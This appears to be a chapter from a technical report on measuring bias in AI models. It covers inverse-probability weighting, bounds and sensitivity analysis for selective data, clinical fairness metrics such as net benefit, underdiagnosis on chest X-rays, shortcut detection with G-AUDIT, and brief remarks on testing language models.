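An analyst who knows how the records were selected can sometimes correct a metric, but one who knows less may be able to give only a range for its true value. In the earlier example, half of the 400 ill people in B have severe disease and half have mild disease that often goes unrecorded. The model finds 180 of the 200 severe cases and 120 of the 200 mild ones.

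### Weighting by known chances

Suppose every severe case enters the records but only a quarter of the mild ones do, which raises measured sensitivity from 75% to 84%. If the service knows the chances of entry, it can count each of the 50 recorded mild cases, 30 of which the model finds, four times:

(180 + 4 × 30) / (200 + 4 × 50) = 75%

Weighting each person by one divided by their chance of entering the data gives the metric's true value. For example, if a mild case has a one-in-four chance of being recorded, each recorded mild case gets a weight of four because it also represents three missing ones.

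Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few people now have a large influence on it. A standard formula, which *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) uses, measures the loss:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

Here the formula gives 400² / 1,000, or 160, so the 250 recorded cases provide about as much precision as 160 equally weighted ones. The 95% interval runs from about 68% to 81%. Without weights it would run from 79% to 88%, which is narrower but excludes the true value. If only one in 20 mild cases were recorded, ten people would each count 20 times, and the 210 recorded cases would provide about as much precision as 38 equally weighted ones.

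That formula assumes the weights are right. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, contrast it with a measure by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng that also counts bias. Meng's measure starts from an exact expression for the error of an unweighted average:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the data, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity, and ρ is the correlation between that quantity and being in the data. Among ill people in B, f is 0.625 and σ is 0.43. The correlation is 0.27, because severe cases are more likely both to enter the records and to be found by the model. The error is therefore 9 points, so the 250 unweighted cases are typically only as accurate as a random sample of about 23. With correct weights, they are as accurate as a random sample of 160.

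### Estimating the chances

Each person's chance of entering the records is usually unknown. Kawano and colleagues describe a common way to estimate it, which requires a random sample of the target population. The analyst combines this sample with the records and fits a model that predicts which of the two each person came from. People who resemble the sample more than the records get larger weights. Sometimes the population's published averages are enough. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) studies weights that make a dataset match those averages.

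Estimated weights work only under two conditions. First, every kind of person must have had some chance of entering the data, which Valdrighi and colleagues also require when they use approved loan applicants to learn about refused ones. Second, among ill people with the same recorded characteristics, entry must be unrelated to whether the model detects their illness. If the service weights by age and distance from the hospital, but people with mild disease stay away regardless of either, the weights will not correct for their absence.

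*Correctness Conditioning as Selection* tests a correction against a known true value. A rate measured in a language model's reasoning was 50.7% across all problems but about 58% across those the model answered correctly. Weighting the correct answers by the number of reasoning steps lowered the estimate only to 56.4%, which removed 23% of the error. A more flexible version of the weighting removed 34%. Whether the model answered correctly evidently depended on more than the number of steps.

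Election surveys show the same weakness on a larger scale. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) examines a survey of 60,000 Americans around the 2024 presidential election. The survey's organisers drew people from census survey data and matched each one to the most similar member of a commercial panel on characteristics such as gender and race. The matched samples still understated Donald Trump's share of the vote, with a typical error of 13 points across states. State samples of 85 to 4,222 people were only as accurate as random samples of 12 to 22 people.

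Chooi then used the average ρ from the 2016 survey to correct the 2024 figures, which reduced the typical error to 5 points. The correction worked because the bias was similar in both elections. A health service that had once measured the distortion in its records could try the same correction, but it would fail if access to doctors had since changed.

### Using a representative sample without outcomes

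De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?*, propose a method for cases where entry into the data depends on something like severity. The method combines selective records that include outcomes with a representative sample that lacks them. For example, a health service might have basic data on all its patients but reliable diagnoses for only some.

The method assumes that ill people fall into several types, and healthy people into several others. Each type must have the same pattern of features in both datasets and in every group, but its share can vary. The method therefore allows for records with too few mild cases, as well as too few ill people overall. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues also assume that the features within each type follow a bell curve.

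An algorithm called expectation–maximization then estimates the types by repeating two steps:

1. Calculate the probability that each person belongs to each type, given the current description of the types.
2. Use those probabilities to update each type's average features, their spread and the type's share of each group.

The results provide a weight for each recorded ill person:

weight = frequency of such features among all ill people in the group / frequency among its recorded ill people

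Suppose the algorithm correctly estimates that half of the ill people in B have mild disease, compared with 20% of those in the records. If the two types have clearly different features, mild cases get a weight of 50/20, or 2.5, and severe cases get 50/80, or 0.625. Mild cases again get four times the weight of severe ones, and the corrected sensitivity is 75%.

A second version uses the recorded ill people from every group, so it works even if the records don't include group membership. It could also help if the records contained mild cases from A but none from B, provided mild disease looks the same in both groups.

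De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues tested the method on 315 artificial datasets for each of six combinations of features and types. Each dataset had 25,000 records, of which 10% or 50% included outcomes. In some tests, one group made up 10% of the representative sample but only 5% of the records with outcomes. When selection was strongest, the uncorrected gaps were off by 25 to 40 points on average. The corrected gaps had much smaller errors, which grew only slightly as selection became stronger. The version that relies on each group's own records was less accurate when both outcomes and members of the smaller group were scarce.

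These tests favoured the method because the artificial data followed its assumptions and the researchers gave it the correct number of types. Real data may not divide into types so neatly.

De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues also applied the correction to MutPred2, a program that predicts whether a genetic variant causes disease. Their outcomes came from ClinVar, a database that contains mainly variants found in patients and often omits the patient's ancestry. For the representative sample, they used 851,704 variants from gnomAD, a database of the general population, each seen in only one ancestry group. Every corrected gap between variants seen in Europeans and those seen in another group was below 2.1 points. The largest gap in sensitivity, 56.6% against 55.5%, was for variants seen in people of African ancestry. They conclude that there is little evidence of unfairness, but nobody knows the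 true gaps, so this result does not test the correction.

### Bounds when some people are missing entirely

If no mild case from B enters the records, the service has nobody to give extra weight to. Suppose it knows from another source that half of B's cases are mild. The model finds 90% of the severe half, and could find anywhere from none to all of the mild half. Its sensitivity in B is therefore between

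0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 0% = 45%

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 100% = 95%

Sensitivity in A is 90%, so the gap could be from 45 points against B to 5 points in B's favour, and the service cannot tell which group the model serves worse. In general, the width of the range equals the share of cases that are missing.

Assumptions can narrow the range. If mild cases are no easier to detect than severe ones, sensitivity in B is at most 90%, which rules out a gap in B's favour. A stronger assumption is that missing outcomes resemble recorded ones among people with the same characteristics. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* shows that this assumption reduces the range to a single value for the paper's measures of accuracy and fairness. If it were applied to the ill people in B without accounting for severity, it would put sensitivity at exactly 90%, which is wrong.

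Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, use partial knowledge to get a narrower range. Their method needs full data from the target population on at least one characteristic that affects entry into the dataset, such as income, and averages and variances for the others. It first identifies which other characteristics seem to affect entry, then gives each recorded person the largest weight that any value of those characteristics could justify. This produces a worst-case figure for the model's prediction error.

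The bound on a model's true error was tested on 255,612 participants in the All of Us research programme, by deliberately selecting some of them and choosing tasks where selection made a model look better than it was. The true error was within the bound in 97% of tests, while the best weighting method gave a figure at least as high as the true error in 82%. This comparison favours the bound, because weighting is meant to estimate the true error and should sometimes fall below it. The bound also applies only to a model's overall error. To bound the gap in error between two groups, an analyst would need the worst case for one group and the best case for the other.

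Bounds can also help when no single dataset contains all the variables a bias test needs. A bank may know its applicants' savings and occupations but not their ethnicity, while census data link occupation to ethnicity. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) find possible joint distributions of savings, occupation and ethnicity that agree with both sources, then calculate the bias metric for each one.

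The simulation covered 1,000 populations, each with its own model. Each population had 25 versions of the two incomplete datasets, for 25,000 tests in total. The two datasets disagreed to some extent in 24 of the 25 versions.

| Metric | Bounds that contained the true value | Average width of the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in selection rates | 100% | 57 points |
| Selection-rate ratio | 100% | 1.83 |

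The bounds' perfect record of containing the true value is guaranteed when the two datasets agree, because the bounds cover every possible combination, including the true one. Bounds 57 points wide will often be compatible with large gaps in either direction.

Ramineni and colleagues also averaged the metric over all possible combinations. Across the simulations, the errors of this average nearly cancelled out, but their standard deviation was 15 points, so a single result could be far off. The bounds can still be useful. In a test on the Adult census records, every possible selection-rate ratio was below 0.8, so the model failed the four-fifths rule whichever combination was true. The method covers only selection rates so far, and the experiments used just three yes-or-no characteristics because the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of characteristics.

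### How much bias would overturn a finding?

A sensitivity analysis reverses the problem. Instead of estimating how many people are missing, the analyst asks how many would have to be missing to change the conclusion. (The name has nothing to do with the sensitivity of a test.)

If no mild case enters the records, measured sensitivity is 90% in both groups, and the model looks fair. Suppose the records leave out m more ill people in B and the model missed all of them. Its true sensitivity is then

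180 / (200 + m)

Twelve missing people are enough to create a gap of more than 5 points, and 40 are enough for a gap of 15. The records contain 1,800 people from B, so 40 is only about 2% of the group. Wrongly recorded outcomes can have a similar effect. If 5% of B's records were for people who were ill but were recorded as healthy and not flagged by the model, B's true sensitivity would be 62%.

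Selection rates are harder to distort because their denominator includes everyone in the group. Adding 12 unflagged people to B's records would lower B's selection rate by only about 0.1 percentage points.

Fawkes and colleagues automate this kind of analysis. The analyst draws a diagram of how the fault in the data arises and sets a limit on its size, such as the share of outcomes that are wrong. A program then searches for the highest and lowest values of the metric that fit both the data and the limit. Repeating the search with different limits shows the limit at which the finding stops being informative.

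In one test, a model was trained on the Adult dataset to satisfy equalized odds. The analysis then allowed for outcomes to be wrong in up to 5% of cases and for up to 5% of the population to be missing from the data. With both at 5%, the true equalized odds gap could have been as large as the metric allows.

Fawkes and colleagues also trained 18 models on each of 14 datasets. Overall, demographic parity was the most robust metric and predictive parity the most fragile. Equalized odds was more fragile than the gap in either of its two error rates, because it takes the larger of the two gaps. The order varied between datasets. On German credit records, for example, the gap in false negative rates was among the most fragile metrics, while the gap in positive predictive values was more robust.

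These results describe the worst case, which may be very unlikely. Extra assumptions can make the range much narrower. For COMPAS, suppose that every recorded rearrest reflects a real offence, but some offences go unrecorded. Suppose also that, among people in the same group who reoffend, the chance of being recorded does not depend on the model's prediction. The measured false negative rate is then correct however many offences are missing. Without the second assumption, it could be wrong. Fawkes and colleagues therefore recommend starting with few assumptions and adding others one at a time, to see which ones the result depends on.

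### Collecting a better test sample

A small random sample can give a better estimate than a large faulty dataset. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) explains that, by Meng's measure, 2.3 million potential voters who chose to respond gave an estimate of Trump's vote share no more accurate than about 400 randomly chosen ones would have. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* found that the two largest of the vaccine surveys were more biased than a much smaller traditional poll.

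Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, object that Meng's framework measures a survey only by its estimate of a population figure and leaves out errors in the answers. They argue that the Facebook survey did well at its intended goals. A biased dataset could still track changes if its bias stayed constant. But both large surveys overestimated how fast vaccine uptake was rising, so an organisation should not assume that a biased test will show the correct trend.

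Even a modest random sample would help the health service. If it scanned 200 people chosen at random from everyone in B, about 20 would have mild disease. If the model had flagged 12 of those 20, the interval for its sensitivity to mild disease would run from about 39% to 78%. Combined with the 90% sensitivity for severe disease, this would narrow the range for overall sensitivity in B from 45–95% to about 64–84%. The model would then clearly be less sensitive in B than in A.

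A random sample does not have to be proportionate. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) draws half of every test sample from each of two groups, whatever their shares of the population. Such oversampling is safe because the analyst sets the selection probabilities and so knows the right weights.

The service could use it when scanning unflagged people to look for missed cases. Scanning a tenth of them in each group, as in the earlier example, takes 810 scans and gives the estimated gap a typical error of about 6 points. Splitting the same 810 scans into 385 in B and 425 in A would reduce the typical error to about 5 points. Each missed case found would then count as four in B and about 15 in A.

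Testers can also focus on people about whom the model is least certain. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) compares this strategy, among others, with random sampling in audits of language models. Models tend to make more mistakes on such cases, so testers need to weight these results too, because a simple average would make the model look worse than it is.

Once the service has a random sample with outcomes, it can estimate the metric more precisely by adding data on patients without outcomes. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, use the sample to predict the missing outcomes from the model's scores and other information, then calculate the metric from the predictions. In audits using health records and medical images, this cut the variance of the estimated gaps by about half, roughly as much as doubling the number of people with outcomes would.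 With a large enough sample, the method corrects for a poor prediction model, but it requires the people with known outcomes to be a random selection. An organisation can guarantee this if it chooses at random whom to test, but not if it relies on patients who happened to see a doctor.

A new sample costs money and may not solve the problem. If many of the people chosen refuse to take part, the service no longer knows how likely each person was to end up in the data.

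### Which assumptions can be checked?

| Method | What the analyst can check | What the available data cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from a random sampling plan | Whether the organisation followed the plan, and how many people refused | Whether those who refused differ from those who took part |
| Estimated weights | Whether every kind of person appears in the records, and whether a few people have very large weights | Whether entry also depends on something unrecorded |
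| Types estimated from data without outcomes | How well the types fit both datasets | Whether ill people of each type look the same inside and outside the records |
| Bounds | The share of missing cases, if another source reports it | Where in the range the true value lies |
| Sensitivity analysis | How large a fault would change the conclusion | Whether the real fault is that large |

Liu and colleagues provide three checks for their method. Two test whether some kinds of people are scarce in the records, for example by measuring how unequal the weights are. The third tests whether people who were likely to enter the records resemble people who were unlikely to, after adjusting for the characteristics thought to affect entry. This third check is only a rough guide because everyone it compares did enter the records.

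Comparing weighted results with outside figures can expose bad weights, but a match doesn't prove that the weights are good. The weighted records may match the true prevalence in B and still contain the wrong mix of mild and severe cases. The election survey resembled the adult population in the characteristics its organisers matched, but it missed Trump's vote share by a wide margin.

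## Bias measurement in clinical AI

Some medical AI models check X-rays for disease, some estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack, and some pick out patients for extra care. The same gap in a model's results between patient groups may do great harm in one of these jobs and matter little in another, so a bias test has to start from what doctors will do with those results.

### Matching the metric to the clinical task

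When a model screens people for disease, a missed case can delay treatment, while a false alarm usually leads to another test. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares false negative rates for three conditions visible on chest X-rays, including fluid around the lungs. For models that predict "no finding", it compares false positive rates, because a false positive there is a missed case.

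For a risk score, calibration usually matters more, because doctors compare the score with a treatment threshold, and people whose risk it underestimates may go without treatment. One study in Tseng and colleagues' review checked the calibration of risk scores for heart disease and fractures within subgroups, using the records of more than a million people for each score.

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (2022) describes an audit of two models that flag patients for a conversation about the care they would want near the end of life. Clinicians named positive predictive value as the most important metric, and it was at least 76% in every setting. But one model tended to have lower sensitivity for Hispanic or Latino men whose recorded race was "Other", which an audit of predictive value alone would have missed.

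### Net benefit

None of these metrics settles how many unnecessary tests are worth accepting to find one more ill person. Net benefit, which the statisticians Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, builds that judgement into the calculation:

net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) / number of people

Here w is the harm of one false positive divided by the benefit of one true positive. If doctors would accept up to nine unnecessary scans to find one ill person, w is 1/9. This implies a risk threshold of 10%, because among people at 10% risk there are nine healthy people for each ill one. In general, w = threshold / (1 − threshold).

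In the worked example, the model's net benefit is

group A: (720 − 720/9) / 8,000 = 8.0%

group B: (300 − 160/9) / 2,000 = 14.1%

The figure for A means that the scans do as much good as finding eight ill people in every hundred with no unnecessary scans.

Group B has the higher net benefit, even though the model misses more of its ill people, because B has more ill people to find. A perfect model would have a net benefit of 10% in A and 20% in B, so this model achieves 80% of what is possible in A and 71% in B. Comparing raw net benefit between groups would therefore be misleading, and comparing the model with the alternatives within each group is more useful.

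| Policy | A, nine unnecessary scans accepted | B, nine accepted | A, nineteen accepted | B, nineteen accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the people the model flags | 8.0% | 14.1% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Scan everyone | 0.0% | 11.1% | 5.3% | 15.8% |
| Scan nobody | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If doctors would accept 19 unnecessary scans per case, scanning everyone in B does more good than using the model as it stands. Scanning the people in B whom the model leaves out would take about 14 unnecessary scans for each extra case, compared with 81 in A. The 15-point gap in sensitivity does not reveal this. (Lowering the model's threshold might do better than either policy.)

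Choosing w is a value judgement, and w need not be the same for everyone. An unnecessary scan is a greater burden for a patient who lives far from the hospital and loses a day's pay to attend.

### What tests of commercial products report

Doctors depend largely on published tests to learn how well a product works for different patients. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) reviewed 545 studies published between 2010 and November 2024, covering 252 radiology products. Of these studies, 392 (72%) described their patients by sex, age, or race and ethnicity, but only 77 (14%) also gave results for those groups.

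| Characteristic | Studies giving patient numbers by group | Studies giving results by group | Studies giving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 | 62 | 59 |
| Age | 79 | 67 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 | 9 | 8 |
| Any of the three | 392 | 83 | 77 |

The 77 studies covered 52 products, so about four out of five products had no study of this kind. Coverage was also uneven, with 34 studies of Lunit Insight CXR, which reads chest X-rays, and only one study each of 135 other products. Of the 34 Lunit studies, 16 had results for at least one set of groups.

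Walston and colleagues found no significant rise over time in the reporting of results by group. The estimated odds of such reporting grew by 4% a year, with a 95% interval from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. Over ten years, that range runs from a fall of a third to a tripling, so the data cannot rule out a real improvement. Studies did become more likely to describe their patients, mainly because more of them gave numbers by age group.

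Manufacturer-funded studies were about as likely as others to report results by group, but this estimate is also imprecise. The true odds could be half as high or nearly twice as high. A single author designed and carried out the review, which adds some risk of mistakes in selecting studies.

Evidence of how AI devices affect patients' health is scarcer still. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials and publications on every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 2025. Only three had studies of outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. So even when a test finds a gap in sensitivity, there is seldom direct evidence of how much harm the gap causes.

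### How low sensitivity could be in one group

An overall result limits how badly a product can perform in any one group, and Walston and colleagues use this to show how little an overall figure guarantees. The worst case is that every missed patient belongs to the same group:

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / group's share

For Lunit Insight CXR, the studies reported an average sensitivity of 84%, and women made up an average of 47% of patients. If women also made up 47% of ill patients, sensitivity for women could be as low as 1 − 0.16 / 0.47, or 66%. Out of 100 ill patients, the product would miss 16, and if all 16 were women, it would find 31 of the 47 women.

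But this assumes that women make up 47% of the ill patients, whereas Walston and colleagues used women's share of all patients. Healthy people do not affect sensitivity, so the formula needs the group's share of ill patients. Sensitivity for women could be as low as 47% if they made up only 30% of the ill patients, but no lower than 73% if they made up 60%.

A group's share of all people can be far from its share of ill people. In the worked example, group B has 20% of the people but a third of the ill people. With an overall sensitivity of 85%, the formula gives a lower limit for group B's sensitivity of 25% if the analyst uses its share of all people, and 55% if the analyst correctly uses its share of ill people. Group B's true sensitivity is 75%.

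Overall sensitivity sets a lower limit on sensitivity within a group, but this limit soon becomes useless as groups get smaller. Asian patients typically made up 14% of the datasets that recorded race or ethnicity. If a group has 14% of the true cases, a product could miss all of them and still have an overall sensitivity of 86%. This is unlikely, since the product would have to find every true case in the other groups, but the overall figure alone cannot rule it out.

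Measuring each group directly takes a lot of patients. Walston and colleagues illustrate this with tests for tuberculosis, assuming a sensitivity of 90% and an interval of 5 points on either side. They calculate that a study would need at least 139 people with tuberculosis of each sex. The simple formula for a confidence interval gives the same answer:

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² = 138.3

If 10% of the patients have tuberculosis, the study needs about 1,400 people of each sex, or 2,800 in total. Walston and colleagues based the example on a study in Lesotho and South Africa that had 1,232 people. They estimated that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets were too small. In the most extreme case, only 0.2% of 3,047 patients had the disease, and the study would have needed more than 85,000 people of each sex.

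Even 139 cases of each sex are too few for a good comparison, because the confidence interval for the gap would extend about 7 percentage points on either side. A study would need about 680 cases of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% in one sex and 85% in the other.

### Underdiagnosis on chest X-rays

Much of the evidence on bias in radiology comes from chest X-rays, because several hospitals have released large collections of them. A standard reference is *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021). According to *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* by Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), the 2021 study found that models were more likely to classify an ill patient's X-ray as clear if the patient was female, younger, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid,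 the US programme for people on low incomes.

Critics objected that the data could have produced part of this gap. One concern is the "no finding" label. In several of these collections, the diagnoses came from software that searched the written reports, not from a radiologist looking at the image. Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, describe such labels as noisy. If the software makes more mistakes in one group, those mistakes can create a gap even when the model treats the groups identically.

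Suppose two groups each have 400 clear X-rays and 600 abnormal ones. In each group, the model calls 380 of the clear X-rays and 120 of the abnormal ones clear. Its false positive rate for "no finding" is 120 out of 600, or 20%, in both. Now suppose the software wrongly labels 40 of the clear X-rays in one group as abnormal, and the model correctly calls 38 of those clear. The measured rate in that group becomes

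(120 + 38) / (600 + 40) = 25%

The result is a false gap of 5 points. Other labelling errors could hide a real gap.

The other concern is who was in the test data. Glocker and colleagues' resampling for age and prevalence, described earlier, removed nearly all of the "no finding" gap between Black and White patients but left the gap for fluid around the lungs. Lotter narrowed the underdiagnosis gap between racial groups by setting separate thresholds for different X-ray views. Hospitals often take one of these views at the bedside of patients too ill to stand, so a group's mix of views can reflect how ill its members are.

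Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether such gaps mean that models recognise disease less well in some groups. They built 117 chest X-ray models, covering 13 findings and nine image-processing networks, and compared racial groups within each of the two hospitals that recorded race. Combining the hospitals' data could have made a difference between hospitals look like a difference between races, because all 552 Hispanic or Latino test patients came from one hospital and 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian test patients came from the other.

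None of the 117 models had a statistically significant racial gap in AUC at either hospital. But at one hospital, 107 models had a significant gap in false positive rates, with a median of 12 extra false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other, 54 did, with a median of 6. Another 299 models gave similar results, including some trained on equal numbers from each racial group.

These results are compatible because AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients within a group. If a model raised every score in one group by 10 points, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but more people in that group, both ill and healthy, would pass a shared threshold. Lotfinia and colleagues found that the group with the lowest false positive rate also tended to have the lowest sensitivity, which fits this explanation. They suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group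 before retraining a model.

A gap in AUC that is not statistically significant may still be real, especially in the smaller groups. Scores may also be higher in one group because the disease is more common there. Using separate thresholds to equalise the error rates would then treat patients with the same risk differently.

### From one hospital to another

Yang and colleagues tested whether a model that is fair at one hospital stays fair elsewhere. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays from a Boston hospital. The models covered four tasks and patient groups defined by age, sex, race, and sex and race combined. Some used ordinary training, while others used methods meant to reduce bias, such as giving more weight to groups with few examples or removing information about group membership from the model's internal representation of each image.

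Ordinary training produced large gaps, up to 30 points between age groups. On new X-rays from the same hospital, several of the methods nearly closed a gap with little loss of AUC. The researchers then tested the models on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less reliably. Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere for 16 combinations of task and characteristic. In five, the correlation was negative, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, it was positive but below 0.5. The correlations ranged from 0.98, for fluid around the lungs by age, to −0.50, for a collapsed lung by sex and race.

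A gap in error rates between women and men can appear when a model is used on X-rays from a different place. Yang and colleagues trained a model to predict "no finding" on X-rays from Stanford, where its false positive rates for women and men differed by only 0.1 percentage points. On the Boston X-rays, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points.

Choosing the model whose internal representation contained the least information about a patient's group led, on average, to a smaller gap at a new hospital than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original one. The average was taken across 42 combinations of dataset, task and characteristic. This method is useful when a developer has no data from the new hospital, but it is less suitable if group membership is medically relevant, as sex is for breast cancer.

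Among models predicting "no finding", those with smaller gaps in false positive rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.85. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem predicts this conflict when prevalence differs.

Only the Boston and Stanford collections recorded race, so the evidence on race is narrower than the number of datasets suggests. For most of the analysis, Yang and colleagues merged the five outside collections into one test set, so some of the gaps between groups could reflect differences between hospitals. Lotfinia and colleagues later avoided this problem by testing each hospital separately, but they did not test any method for removing gaps, so their results do not show whether a correction would carry over to other hospitals.

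If a hospital's own records lack information on sex or ethnicity, Walston and colleagues suggest testing the product on a benchmark dataset that has it. Such a test could reveal a weakness in the product, but Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the gap between groups among the hospital's own patients could be quite different.

### Metrics used in studies of bias reduction

*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 studies of ways to reduce bias in clinical models. Some of the studies used several metrics. The review stops at November 2022, before large language models became common in medicine.

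| Metric | Studies |
|---|---|
| Accuracy equality (overall accuracy, or a related error rate) | 16 |
| Demographic parity and similar metrics | 9 |
| Calibration | 8 |
| Equal opportunity | 6 |
| Equalized odds | 3 |
| Score-based metrics (typical scores) | 1 |

The most common metric, accuracy equality, suits few clinical tasks because it can hide a much larger gap in missed cases, as in the worked example. The metrics in the review do not include net benefit. None of the studies measured individual or counterfactual fairness, which is understandable because both are hard to measure.

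Thirty of the 35 studies reported that their method reduced bias, but this is weak evidence of what would work in a hospital. The studies had no common definition of success, none asked patients or clinicians how large an improvement would matter, and none tested a method in real clinical use. Gadhoumi and colleagues also suspect that researchers are less likely to publish failures. Their classification warrants some caution because it lists Obermeyer and colleagues' work on health costs among the studies with no observable effect, although changing the predicted outcome in that work greatly reduced the measured bias.

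Tseng and colleagues' review covers studies up to 2024, but the later ones do not fill this gap. Of its 16 studies, 11 provide only preliminary technical evidence. The other five tested a method on clinical data with stronger validation, but none of the 16 tested one in routine care.

### Finding shortcuts in training data

A model can reach the right answer for the wrong reason, which researchers call shortcut learning. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of skin images from two clinics, a general clinic and a cancer clinic that used a different camera and often placed a ruler beside a growth to measure it. A model can learn to associate rulers with cancer, which does not help a patient who takes a photograph at home. As with other faults in the data, randomly splitting the images into training and test sets would not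 reveal the problem.

Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, present a tool called G-AUDIT that looks for such patterns before anyone trains the final model. The team came from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA, and ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported the study's journal publication in July 2026. For every recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of an image, G-AUDIT estimates two quantities:

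- Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis.
- Detectability is how well a model can work out the attribute from the image, text or measurements.

An attribute is a likely shortcut if it strongly predicts the diagnosis and is easy to detect in the image. The model cannot use a ruler that predicts cancer but is outside the picture, and it gains nothing by using one that is visible but equally common in both clinics.

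The tool measures utility by mutual information, which is the reduction in uncertainty about the diagnosis Y from knowing the attribute A:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose half of 1,000 images show cancer, so that the uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If 80% of the images from one clinic show cancer and 20% of those from the other do, knowing the clinic reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, and the utility is 0.28. It would be zero if both clinics had the same share of cancers and 1 if every cancer came from the same clinic. (G-AUDIT also adjusts for chance.)

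To measure detectability, the tool trains a separate model to predict each attribute and tests it on records not used in training. Where the disease affects the image, the tool does this separately for people with and without the disease. Otherwise, an attribute might seem detectable only because the disease is visible.

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions.

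| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The most likely shortcuts were the year and the size of the image, which can indicate the camera or the clinic. They remained detectable even after the researchers resized every image to the same dimensions. An audit that considered only patients' characteristics would have missed them.

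These utilities look small, so Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much they could harm a model's performance. They added an artificial mark to the images that matched the diagnosis to a chosen degree, trained a model, then tested it on images in which the mark pointed to the wrong diagnosis. For a mark about as informative as the year or image size, AUC fell by around 0.2. This is a worst case, because real conditions are unlikely to reverse a pattern so completely.

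The tool also works on text and tables. In doctors' notes, the researchers looked for shortcuts that a model could use to recognise language that stigmatises patients. The clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. A model that relied on specialty could still perform differently by race and sex, because every obstetrics and gynaecology patient was female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In intensive-care records, missing values were among the easiest attributes to detect. They can act as a shortcut if hospitals differ in which tests they order.

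G-AUDIT does not measure gaps in model performance between groups. Skin colour had a utility of zero in ISIC, but a model trained on those images could still work poorly on dark skin if they included too few examples of it. A high score does not always indicate a fault, because the attribute may have a real medical link to the disease, and an expert must judge whether it does. The tool can examine only recorded attributes of people in the dataset.

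### Documenting health datasets

The 29 STANDING Together recommendations aim to make such omissions easier to see. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2025) set them out in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, and more than 350 people in 58 countries contributed to them. Under the first of their two parts, people who compile a dataset should describe who is in it, how it was created and what its limitations are. Under the second, people who use a dataset should consider which groups a model might put at risk, check how well the model works for those groups and report what they find.

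Alderman and colleagues intend the recommendations to prompt questions, not to serve as a checklist for organisations. They hold that every dataset has limitations and that failing to describe them is a further limitation. Walston and colleagues cite the recommendations in urging researchers to describe their patients even when they expect no difference between groups, because a model may pick up patterns that nobody anticipated.

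Documentation depends on what its compilers know. The health service in the worked example could not list mild cases that no doctor had seen, but it could record where its patients live and where the local population lives. Comparing the two would show that people far from the hospital rarely appear in the data.

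## Testing language models with written prompts

A hospital's risk score makes one kind of prediction about one kind of person, but a large language model, which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answers almost any written request, whether about chest pain or computer code. Most of its replies are not decisions about people and cannot be checked against a true outcome, so nobody can calculate a sensitivity or a positive predictive value for the model as a whole.

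For this reason, *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) does not set a fixed target for such systems, such as requiring each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. It recommends that developers disclose a system's context and supply chain, and test it with different designs and inputs. A company that uses a language model for one job, such as sorting applications, can still calculate the usual metrics for that job.

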